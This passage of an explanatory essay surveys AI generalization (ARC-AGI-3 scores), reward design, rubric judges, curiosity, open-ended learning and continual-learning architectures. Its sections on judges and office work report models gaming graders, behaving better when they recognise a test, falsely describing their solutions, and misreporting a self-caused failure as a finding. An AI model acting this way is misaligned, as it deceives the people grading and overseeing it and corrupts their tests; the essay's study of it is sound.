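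The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The later results come from ARC Prize and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, on the year's final standings:

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.4% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
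| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The new baseline can't explain this. Even if it had doubled the allowance on every level, scores would at most have quadrupled, which would raise 0.4% to 1.6%.

Models also came to score highly on the earlier benchmarks, though ARC-AGI-1 took longer. They needed four years to get from 0% to 5% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in late 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model scored 37.6% in ARC Prize's analysis of 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8% on ARC Prize's current leaderboard.

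### Better reasoning, more practice or a better setup

Training on similar puzzles accounts for some of the gains. The o3 system had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* warned that models' reasoning was still tied to their existing knowledge, and described new forms of contamination, in which a model benefits from earlier exposure to the benchmark. In one case, a model used the benchmark's color coding even though its instructions hadn't mentioned it. ARC-AGI-3 has had public example games since March, so companies could have built thousands of similar games to train their models on.

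However, practice on one format doesn't automatically carry over to the other. On the leaderboard, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.8%. Wherever these models got their skill with static grids, it helped little with exploring a game. The top models must have gained something more, and they can't have memorized the solutions, because ARC Prize scores them on private games.

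How much practice on imitations would matter is partly a question about meta-learning. Lake and Baroni's network practiced on many languages to learn the next one quickly, as a system might practice on a thousand games, and it did become able to learn new languages of the same kind. Calling this cheating would be unfair, but the ability may not extend to a job with no levels and no clear ending.

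Networks trained only on puzzles can solve a large part of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without learning from trillions of words, although they can do nothing else. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small transformer from random weights in an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. The training set included the solved examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the test puzzles themselves. The network reached 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a network of 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.7% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, well above the 24% of the previous year's winning entry.

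The effect of the setup is easier to measure, because ARC Prize ran the same models both ways. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the adapted setup also preserves its reasoning and uses compaction. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about 30 points from the change, and Gemini 4 Argon gained almost 48. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued for such a change in July. The Decoder noted that the standard setup at the time discarded a model's reasoning after every action.

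The adapted setup seems to help GPT-6 Astra by providing continuity from one move to the next, which seems to matter more than long deliberation before each move. In the standard setup, raising the reasoning effort from low to the maximum lifted the model's score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasized. People have this continuity automatically and don't have to write down what happened a minute ago when they play a maze game, so the adapted score is arguably the fairer one to compare with theirs. ARC Prize disagrees, holding that a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard setup.

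Memory is fairly neutral help, but some setups also supply a method. Zeng and colleagues' scaffold has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything observed so far, and plan inside it. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 95.4% without changing its weights, although the second figure includes reruns, at a higher effort setting, of the games it had done worse on. In that setup, people had already decided that the model should approach an unknown game as a physicist would. GPT-6 Astra seems to need less prompting. ARC Prize observed that, when given a place to run code, it built its own maze solver, added combat rules and a model of the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

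A good scaffold also lets a system score well on much weaker hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open model that scored 75.6% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard while running offline on a single graphics processor. Its agents try short batches of actions, then write down confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. No weights were trained on the test games, so all learning about them happened in the context and the agents' files. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices together, which is consistent with the gain coming from a better arrangement of known parts.

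Under all of these explanations, the model itself still contributes. A scaffold can preserve an observation, but it can't supply the rules of a game that its designers have never seen. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines, but wrote that Astra had matched and surpassed them on this measure. ARC Prize's replays showed a fairly abrupt pattern in which a leading model, once it understood how a game worked, usually carried out the solution about as efficiently as a person.

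ARC Prize nonetheless declined to call the model an AGI. The organization acknowledges that its games, which have a definite goal and always respond to an action in the same way, don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the system impressive but thought the key question was how robustly it could build models of new environments. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 is due in early 2027 and will test whether a system can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

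### Do models generalize worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, learns every known technique and becomes one of the best in the world with a student who practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks current models are a more extreme version of the first. He used this comparison to explain why models did well on tests but made basic mistakes in ordinary work.

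Four months later, the launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 seemed to prove him right, since people could finish the games while the models made almost no progress. The scores from September onward count against him, at least if generalizing means handling a new problem with little experience of it. A claim that models are dramatically worse than people at this in every domain is no longer tenable.

His student comparison is more convincing. A model that practiced on thousands of small games and then excelled at ARC-AGI-3 would be just like the first student, and we can check this by looking at its "career". GPT-6.2 Astra had a perfect score in the adapted setup but was among the models that fell short on Epoch AI's own office tasks. Those tasks differ from the games in many ways besides novelty, including their length and the lack of a clear criterion for success, so poor generalization may not be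 the only reason. But a person who learned unfamiliar games faster than nearly everyone else would probably be more consistent at office work.

Sutskever also anticipated the objection that people only seem to learn quickly because evolution prepared them. He accepts this for seeing and walking. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and evolution can't have prepared anyone for those, so he infers that people have a better way of learning and not just a better starting point. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this inference, because either people or models could do better through what they already know. Its games rely on basic ideas such as objects and space, which people have from infancy, and the models have been trained on trillions of words.

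A direct test would give a machine as much experience as a person has and then measure what it can learn. BabyLM takes the first step for language by training models on 100 million words, from which they learn a good deal of grammar. None of them can learn a new game, school subject or summer job nearly as well as a fourteen-year-old can, so Sutskever's claim still holds for total experience.

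## Where rewards and goals come from

A fourteen-year-old also chooses much of what she learns. She may spend a summer learning the guitar although nobody assigns or grades it. Reinforcement learning needs a reward before it can begin, and so far a developer has nearly always supplied it. Oh notes that a standard learner needs a new reward function for every new task, and that getting a system to form its own goals is still a major open challenge.

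Verifiable rewards don't help with most of what people do. No program can grade a eulogy or a lesson plan, and a decision to close a branch office may take years to prove right or wrong.

### Could one simple reward be enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximize reward. In the paper's example, a squirrel is rewarded only for becoming less hungry. To get enough nuts, it has to recognize good ones, climb, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them, so memory and deception need no separate rewards. The choice of reward may not matter much. An agent that earns +1 for each round pebble it collects could eventually benefit from understanding tides, persuading people to help or founding a pebble company.

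The best evidence for the hypothesis is AlphaZero, which was rewarded only for winning at Go and still discovered new openings and learned when to play safe. But a Go board is a very simple world, and the hypothesis is about worlds as complex as nature.

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called Silver and colleagues' claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". He has a point, because an observer can describe almost any behavior afterward as maximizing some reward. Silver and colleagues accept this, but they mean something stronger, that abilities will appear even when nobody chose the reward to produce them. Researchers could test this by giving a learner a simple reward in a rich world and seeing whether language appears, but nobody has built a simulated world rich enough.

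Even if the hypothesis is true, current methods may not be sufficient, because it doesn't specify how to build an agent that maximizes reward. Silver and colleagues say that a good reward-maximizing agent might use "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and they offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to squeezing every goal into a single number. Suppose a household robot can vacuum all day (10 for cleanliness, 0 for quiet), do nothing (0 and 10) or tidy by hand (4 and 4). With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, the usual combined reward is

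$$R = w \cdot \text{cleanliness} + (1-w)\cdot \text{quiet}$$

The weighted sum is $10w$ for vacuuming, $10(1-w)$ for doing nothing and 4 for tidying by hand. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no choice of $w$ makes the robot tidy by hand, although many families would prefer that. A designer could instead use the smaller of the two scores, which is also a single number and would favor tidying by hand. The example is therefore a stronger argument against weighted sums than against using a single number in general.

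Their argument about changing goals is more convincing. When a baby falls asleep, quiet matters more. A robot that has learned only from the total reward has to learn again, whereas one that has learned to predict cleanliness and quiet separately can immediately give quiet more weight. Animals also seem to have many separate drives. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal feels hunger, thirst and pain, and it can put off eating for hours while it deals with an injury.

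### Rewards from measured effects

*Reward is Enough*, a set of slides from a McGill University course, summarizes the 2021 hypothesis and suggests "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better slogan. The slides also include the question of whether anyone can come up with the right reward functions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose taking reward functions from the world.

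They object to what they call human prejudgement. If someone scores a cake recipe before anyone has baked the cake, they may give an unusual but excellent recipe a low score, and the agent will then never discover that it works. A grounded reward comes from the consequences, such as people reporting whether the cake was tasty. An agent that tutors students in a language could be rewarded based on their exam results, and one that assists a materials scientist based on the measured strength of a new alloy.

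An agent that maximized one such measurement forever would be hard to direct. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a second neural network that turns a user's goal into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The user occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and the network adjusts to these reports. The agent could then learn mostly from measurements, with a little human judgment to guide it.

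Cursor already does something similar when it rewards its coding agent for edits that stay in the code, which led the agent to avoid risky edits. Health measurements would be at least as easy to improve in the wrong way. Exercise lowers a person's resting heart rate, but so do beta blockers. The user's feedback can correct this only if she notices the problem.

Effects in the world are also slow and noisy. Suppose a piece of advice adds five minutes to a person's sleep, which varies by about 60 minutes from night to night. After $n$ nights, the average has a standard error of $60/\sqrt{n}$ minutes. It takes 576 nights to bring this down to 2.5 minutes, half the size of the effect. Pooling data from thousands of users solves the problem for advice that suits everyone, but not for advice that suits only her. The proposal looks much better for laboratory experiments and online sales, where results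 come quickly, than for another of its examples, an agent rewarded for reducing carbon dioxide.

*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post, broadly agrees with Silver and Sutton but objects that they leave out learning from other people through language. A hiker who hears that a mushroom is poisonous doesn't have to eat it to find out. Language models already learn a great deal this way, so grounded rewards would probably add to pretraining rather than replace it.

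### Judges and written rubrics

Developers who can't wait for consequences use a learned judge, usually a language model that reads an answer and grades it. The reward models in RLHF are an early form of this, but they give no reasons for a score. A newer approach supplies the judge with a rubric, a written list of things a good answer should do. The judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items met:

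$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets item $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the item's weight. Take a parent's question about a newborn with a fever. The rubric might give 5 points for telling the parent to call a doctor at once, 3 for stating the right temperature threshold and 2 for plain language. An answer that gets the threshold wrong but meets the other two items earns 0.7.

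In 2025, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train a model with 7 billion weights on medical questions. It scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than models trained with a judge that gave only an overall rating. But HealthBench also uses a language model to grade answers against rubrics, so the training had the same form as the test.

The same year, Zenan Huang and colleagues at Ant Group built more than 10,000 rubrics for open-ended work such as creative writing. With only about 5,000 training examples, they improved a model with 30 billion weights by 5.2% on open-ended benchmarks. So reward can improve work that no program can check, at least by the judges' standards.

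### Answers that please the judge

Huang and colleagues also found that their model learned to raise its scores by opening with praise for the question or by describing its own advice as thorough and expert. They added a rubric to penalize such phrases.

In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues, working with Tencent's AI laboratory, found a more extreme case. They used a language model as a judge, and it only had to decide whether an answer matched the known correct one, which should be much easier than grading an essay. During one training run, the answers shrank to a few words, such as "Thought process:", with nothing after them, and the judge accepted them as correct. Training a new judge on about 20,000 examples of such empty openings, labeled as wrong, nearly eliminated the problem. But the researchers could fix it only because they had noticed it, and wrong answers that neither they nor the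 judge detect will keep earning reward.

The most capable models still exploit graders, although it has become harder to measure how often. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, LessWrong, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on tasks with a tempting shortcut. On one task, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. With the same line, the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%.

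Across a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 still exploited a weak grader in a separate, ordinary programming benchmark, and in some runs it falsely described its own solution. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they don't show what in the training caused the behavior. They suggest that part of the apparent progress in honesty comes from recognizing tests. If so, a developer who uses such tests to check whether a reward has gone wrong will underestimate the problem.

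### Curiosity and the noisy television

A child with a new toy has no judge and no rubric, and yet she explores it. Researchers imitate this with an intrinsic reward, which the learner generates for itself. The best-known version pays an agent for being surprised:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \left\|\hat\phi_{t+1} - \phi(s_{t+1})\right\|^2$$

Here $\phi(s_{t+1})$ is a list of numbers describing the situation that follows the agent's action, and $\hat\phi_{t+1}$ is the world model's prediction of it. The error is large when the agent reaches something its model hasn't yet learned to predict. As the model improves, the reward there shrinks and the agent moves on.

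Deepak Pathak and colleagues at Berkeley tried using curiosity as a reward in *Super Mario Bros.* in 2017. Their agent received no reward from the game and still learned to get through more than 30% of the first level. Curiosity suits this game well because dying sends Mario back to the start, a part of the level the agent can already predict.

Rewarding an agent for its prediction error works less well in a world with randomness. Suppose a television shows static, in which each pixel is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 that learning cannot reduce. The agent can therefore earn more reward by watching static than by exploring a new room. Pathak's group had tried to avoid this problem by encoding only the parts of the scene that matter for the agent's own actions. But in 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues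 put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent a remote control, so that its own actions changed the picture. The agent's progress toward the goal of the maze slowed drastically.

An older idea, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the improvement in the predictions and not the size of the error:

$$r^{\text{LP}} = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

where $e$ is the average prediction error before and after some practice. With made-up figures, the two rewards compare as follows:

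| What the agent looks at | Error before | Error after | Reward for surprise | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar corridor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| A new room | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Television static | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Rewarding learning progress sends the agent to the new room and keeps it away from material that is still far too hard, where it would make no progress either. But the agent has to measure progress as the difference between its errors at two different times, and that difference is unreliable when both measurements are noisy.

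A more basic problem is that learning progress can identify what an agent is able to learn next, but not what is worth learning. For example, an agent that memorizes a phone book makes steady progress for weeks, because each page is new and learnable.

### Programs that invent their own tasks

An agent can explore only what its environment contains. In open-ended learning, a system also produces new environments or tasks, ideally without end. Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber AI Labs built a well-known example in 2019, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET). It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses and invents the courses as it goes:

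1. Start with one flat course and one untrained walker.
2. Train every walker for a while on its own course.
3. Copy a course whose walker does well, and change the copy at random, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
4. Discard the new course if it is too easy or too hard for the current walkers. Of the remaining ones, prefer those that differ most from earlier courses.
5. From time to time, try the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
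6. Retire the oldest courses once there are more than 20, and go back to step 2.

POET produced courses with wide gaps, tall stumps and rough ground, along with walkers that could cross them. New walkers trained directly on these courses failed, often because they learned to stop safely in front of an obstacle. Training walkers on a series of courses that got steadily harder, in a direct path toward the same target, didn't solve the hardest ones either.

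The exchanges in step 5 explain much of the difference. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee, which worked well enough that small changes only made it worse. POET copied this walker to a course with stumps, where it had to stand to get over them. When the upright walker returned to the flat course, it was faster than the one that had stayed. Without such exchanges, POET never solved a course in the hardest category.

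POET generates its own courses, but it describes each one with just a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps and the roughness of the ground, so it will never generate one with a door. People chose the reward for moving forward, and it stays the same throughout.

Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues (2025), applies a similar idea to language models. One model writes small programming puzzles and also tries to solve them, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. The model gets no reward for writing a puzzle that it always or never solves. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so a puzzle solved in two of eight attempts gives 0.75. The system runs each program twice and rejects it if the results differ, which keeps out programs with random output. Starting from a coding model with 7 billion weights, training this way raised the average score on mathematics and programming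 tests by about 10 points, to 50.4%, without using problems written by people. However, the model had already learned from human text in pretraining, and all the puzzles had answers that a program could check.

In 2023, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI, a system that uses a language model to choose interesting tasks and avoid those that are learnable but pointless. Agents guided this way learned more worthwhile tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone. But OMNI again relies on a learned model's judgment, this time for the harder problem of deciding what is worth doing. In Sutton's OaK design, the agent sets its own subproblems as it goes.

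### Judgment in real office work

The quality of a model's judgment therefore matters for more than grading. The most direct evidence is probably Epoch AI's hand-graded study of its own office work, which includes tasks such as designing a graphic or planning a research project. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), each task has a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from a human employee, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model.

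In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In the November round, according to Hong, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard on any task. Yet these two models are roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, so its benchmarks don't measure something that matters a good deal in this kind of work.

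A model that scores 65% may have met the easier items, so it isn't necessarily 65% of the way to doing the job. The errors are more informative than the averages. Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but its chart was too crowded to communicate its point, while a human designer given the same task drew a simple one.

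The November round found a similar pattern. Models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the most important findings. Hong also reports that they preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for any plan to let a model supply its own rewards, because a model that ranks its crowded chart above the designer's simple one will learn to make more crowded charts.

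No model met the standard on any task, but this result needs careful interpretation. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. If the company keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always look hard. The result also comes from one small organization with its own demanding standards.

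The study tests models' judgment in pursuing goals that other people set. Epoch AI's staff chose the tasks and wrote the rubrics, so even a perfect score would not show whether a model could find a project worth doing. Research planning comes closest to testing this, and there the models suggested promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models more freedom. Each had to devise a new training method, which was compared with a recent one by human researchers that the models hadn't seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the human method was a published success and most human ideas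 also fail. The models still didn't have to decide what to improve. Testing that would require letting a model pick its own research problem and then judging the choice, which even experienced scientists often can't do until years later.

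## Two designs for one continually learning system

Engineers choose the data that today's AI systems train on, decide when training switches from prediction to reward, and usually define the reward too. Two proposals would leave most of these decisions to the system, which would keep learning for as long as it runs. One is by Yann LeCun, the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux and the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik, and the other is Richard Sutton's OaK. Both rely on planning with a learned world model, but they differ on how much a learner should start with and where its early experience should come from.

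### Systems A, B and M

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, compare current training to an assembly line staffed by engineers. By contrast, a toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child use it, listen to an adult or imagine what she could do with it, and she switches between these ways of learning by herself.

In this design, System A learns by observation. It covers every method that builds a predictive model from incoming data, including language pretraining and V-JEPA. Babies also learn this way. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialized in human faces, although nobody trained them to. System B learns by action, through reinforcement learning and planning. Babies learn to walk this way, by rolling, crawling and wobbling rather than by copying adults.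 System M, for meta-control, selects which of the two runs, what data it gets and whether it learns or only operates.

Systems A and B can make up for each other's weaknesses. System A can't choose its data, and it has trouble telling causes from correlations. If it only watches a kitchen, it may notice that the light comes on whenever someone enters, without learning that the switch turns it on. System B can learn this by pressing the switch. But it learns by trial and error, which is impractical in a large space of actions. A robot may have 200 or more independent movements, and even two choices for each would give at least $2^{200}$ combinations, or about $10^{60}$.

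System A makes this manageable by giving B short descriptions of situations and actions, a world model to plan with, and an intrinsic reward for exploring where predictions are poor. B gives A better data. It can turn the camera toward something puzzling or pick up an object to see the back. Even when B is only pursuing a goal, it produces a record of actions and their effects. MuZero and Dreamer already combine the two systems in games, but their engineers chose a fixed way for the parts to work together.

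### Learning to open a jar by watching

Imitation needs all three systems. Suppose a robot must learn to open a jar by watching a person who never touches the robot's controls. Dupoux and colleagues describe what A and B do in such a case. M's role, as described below, follows from their general account of M.

1. **Play.** System B tries out movements, and System A learns to predict their effects. M sends A's prediction errors back to B as a reward, so B repeats the movements that A can't yet predict.
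2. **Watching.** A person sits down and picks up a jar. M treats a face as a signal that something worth learning may follow, so it has B point the camera there and switches A to learning. The video contains no motor commands, so A has to infer what actions would explain the changes it sees.
3. **Translation.** The person's hand has a different shape from the gripper, and the robot sees it from outside. A has to work out which of the robot's own movements correspond to the person's, or else settle for copying the result, a jar with its lid off.
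4. **Practice.** M passes this goal to B, which plans with A's world model and tries. If the lid keeps slipping, M can switch back to watching.

Most current robots don't need the translation, because a person steers their arms directly and the recordings already contain the right commands. This works, but every new skill requires human labor. Dreamer 4 came close to step 2 when it learned from Minecraft videos with very few recorded key presses. But it had nothing to translate, because the players in the videos had the same virtual body.

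### A controller that doesn't learn

System M receives a few numbers about the learner's state and opens or closes connections between A, B and a memory of past episodes. It never handles images or motor commands. Dupoux and colleagues write System M as a policy $\pi(a^m \mid s^m)$, where $s^m$ is the learner's internal state and $a^m$ is the change to the connections. The state includes uncertainty and learning progress, bodily signals such as low energy, and alarms from built-in detectors for things like a stranger's direct gaze. These detectors can be very simple. For example, babies' preference for faces seems to be a preference for a dark T shape on a light background.

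Sleep is the clearest example of M in animals. The brain cuts off the senses and muscles while its memory, prediction and action systems replay the day's experiences. A robot could do the same overnight, which would also help protect it against catastrophic forgetting.

A and B change throughout life, but M stays fixed, mainly because the three parts would otherwise have trouble getting started. M relies on A's estimates of its own uncertainty, and A relies on M to choose its data. If A started out wrongly 99% confident about everything while M was still learning when to rely on A's estimates, M might stop sending A new data, and the mistaken confidence would last. Animals avoid this because they inherit a nervous system that already guides their learning, and the paper proposes to give machines the same advantage.

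People seem to be an exception, because they learn how to learn. The paper admits that a fixed M "may seem a bit extreme" given what schools do. It answers that M only needs a fixed habit of attending to teachers, and A and B can learn everything the teacher says. I find this hard to reconcile with some ordinary cases.

A student who finds that testing herself works better than rereading, and studies differently from then on, seems to have changed her rule for switching between kinds of learning. But the fixed M is attractive in practice because engineers could inspect and restrict the learner at a single point.

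### A million childhoods

If M doesn't learn during life, something else has to produce it. Dupoux and colleagues propose two nested loops, modeled on evolution and development:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_{0:K},\,B_{0:K})$$

$$(A_0, B_0, M) = \text{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(M, A_i, B_i, \text{Env})$$

The numbers $\phi$ act as genes that determine the initial versions of A and B, and all of M. In the inner loop, A and B learn for $K$ steps in an environment, Env, under M's control. A fitness function $\mathcal{L}$ then scores the whole life (lower is better), and the outer loop adjusts $\phi$ to give the next generation a better start. People write only the fitness function and the environments.

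An entire life gives the outer loop just one data point, and the paper expects it to need millions of simulated lives. A toy calculation gives an idea of the cost. Take LeCun's figure of 16,000 waking hours by the age of four, which is 57.6 million seconds, and suppose the learner takes in ten inputs a second. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per input. With a small network of 1 billion weights, one childhood then costs

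$$6 \times 10^9 \times 5.76 \times 10^8 \approx 3.5 \times 10^{18}$$

operations, and a million childhoods cost $3.5 \times 10^{24}$. That is about what DeepSeek spent on pretraining V3, so it sounds affordable. But the assumptions are generous. If each input were an image cut into 100 patches and the network had 100 billion weights, the cost would be 10,000 times higher, and neither figure includes running the simulator.

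The waiting time could be a worse problem, because lives within a generation can run in parallel, but the next generation can't start until they all have scores. With 1,000 generations of 1,000 lives each, and a simulator 100 times faster than real time, each generation takes 160 hours and the whole process takes about 18 years.

Shorter lives would help a lot, but they may limit what the system learns. Lake and Baroni's meta-learning network uses the same scheme on a small scale, with invented languages instead of childhoods. It had trouble outside the family of languages it had practiced on, which suggests that short, similar lives produce a narrow learner. Dupoux and colleagues would start with simple environments and gradually make them more varied. They think fully autonomous learners with a broad scope are "probably decades away".

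### LeCun's earlier design, and a much older one

LeCun proposed a forerunner of this design in 2022. It joined a learned world model to a planner that searched for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Part of the cost was built in, like pain or hunger, and part was learned. A module called the configurator prepared all the other modules for each task, much as System M would.

LeCun now chairs AMI Labs. Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at $1.03 billion. It also describes preprints from LeCun's circle in late May 2026, including theoretical support for JEPA's training target and evidence that current models remain brittle. This work concerns the world model, as does H-JEPA, which he co-authored. It would improve System A, but it isn't a System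 M.

The idea of a single architecture for all of cognition is much older than deep learning. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, chooses actions by matching if-then rules against a working memory. When the rules don't settle a choice, Soar creates a subgoal, searches for an answer and stores the result as a new rule, so it can act at once next time. MuZero similarly trains its network to predict the action choices that its search produces. John Anderson's ACT family of architectures also combined rules with memory, and was meant to reproduce human performance in detail. Programmers generally had to supply the symbols and starting rules for such systems, a job deep learning can now do from raw data.

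### Options, the building blocks of OaK

Sutton instead starts with a learner that has almost nothing built in. After he lectured at MIT in May 2026, the student newspaper The Tech (2026) reported that he regards language models as a "dead end" for superintelligence. His design, OaK (Options and Knowledge), has no separate training phase. An agent acts, receives a single reward signal, and learns from its own experience for as long as it runs.

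Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists three special features. Every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in five steps. The abstractions are built from options. An option $o$ is a pair:

$$o = (\pi_o, \beta_o)$$

An option $o$ has a policy $\pi_o(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in situation $s$, and a stopping probability $\beta_o(s)$. For example, the option "walk to the door" has a policy that moves the agent toward the door and a stopping probability of 1 at the door and 0 elsewhere. A single action counts as an option that always stops after one step, so a planner can treat "lift a finger" and "fly to Paris" in the same way.

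Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried out most of the process in a world of 72 squares, with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other, but it gets a reward of −1 for each step on a patch of floor between the start and the hallway. The discount factor is 0.99.

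### Five steps from a feature to a plan

An OaK agent would first have to invent a feature, a number that describes some aspect of the situation. In this world, the researchers supplied the feature, which is 1 in the hallway and 0 everywhere else.

It then poses a subtask, which is to bring about the feature while still collecting reward. The agent gets credit for stopping in situation $s$ according to

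$$z_i(s) = \hat v(s) + (\bar w_i - w_i)\,x_i(s)$$

Here $\hat v(s)$ is the estimated value of the situation for the main task, $x_i(s)$ is the feature, $w_i$ is what the feature currently adds to the estimate, and $\bar w_i$ is one of the highest values $w_i$ has had. Suppose holding an umbrella adds 0.8 to the expected reward on wet days and nothing on dry days. The subtask gives a bonus of 0.8 for ending up with the umbrella even on a dry day, so the agent already has a routine for fetching it when rain comes. If the umbrella's value never changed, the agent could learn it once, and the subtask would not help with planning.

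Next, the agent learns an option that solves the subtask, by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K}\gamma^{\,j-1}R_j + \gamma^{\,K-1} z_i(S_K)\right]$$

where $R_j$ is the reward at step $j$ and $S_K$ the situation in which the option stops. It stops once stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. Because the sum includes ordinary reward, the learned option goes around the costly patch. With a bonus 100 times as large, the agent learned to march straight through it. The agent moved at random during this training and still learned the option, so it doesn't have to follow an option to learn it.

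The fourth step is to learn a model of the option. The model predicts the total reward on the way and where the agent will end up, discounted by how long it takes. The safe route from the start to the hallway takes 12 steps, so the model predicts a reward of 0 and gives arrival in the hallway a weight of $0.99^{12} = 0.886$.

Finally, the agent plans with its models by repeatedly updating its estimate $V$ of each situation's value:

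$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_o\left[r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s')\right]$$

where $r$ and $p$ are the two parts of the option's model. The goal is six steps beyond the hallway, which makes the hallway worth $0.99^5 = 0.951$. From the start, the option is therefore worth $0 + 0.886 \times 0.951 = 0.843$, exactly the value of the best route. The planner gets this answer in one look ahead, whereas with single actions it has to carry the value back square by square.

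In the experiment, planning with this option was much faster than planning with single actions. An option that took the shortest path to the hallway, through the costly patch, made planning slower than having no option. So an agent that invents its own subtasks has to choose them well. Sutton and colleagues found a similar advantage in a larger world with four rooms and some randomness. Learning the models took a lot of experience, however. In the two-room world, planning became nearly optimal after about 20,000 random steps, or some 280 per square.

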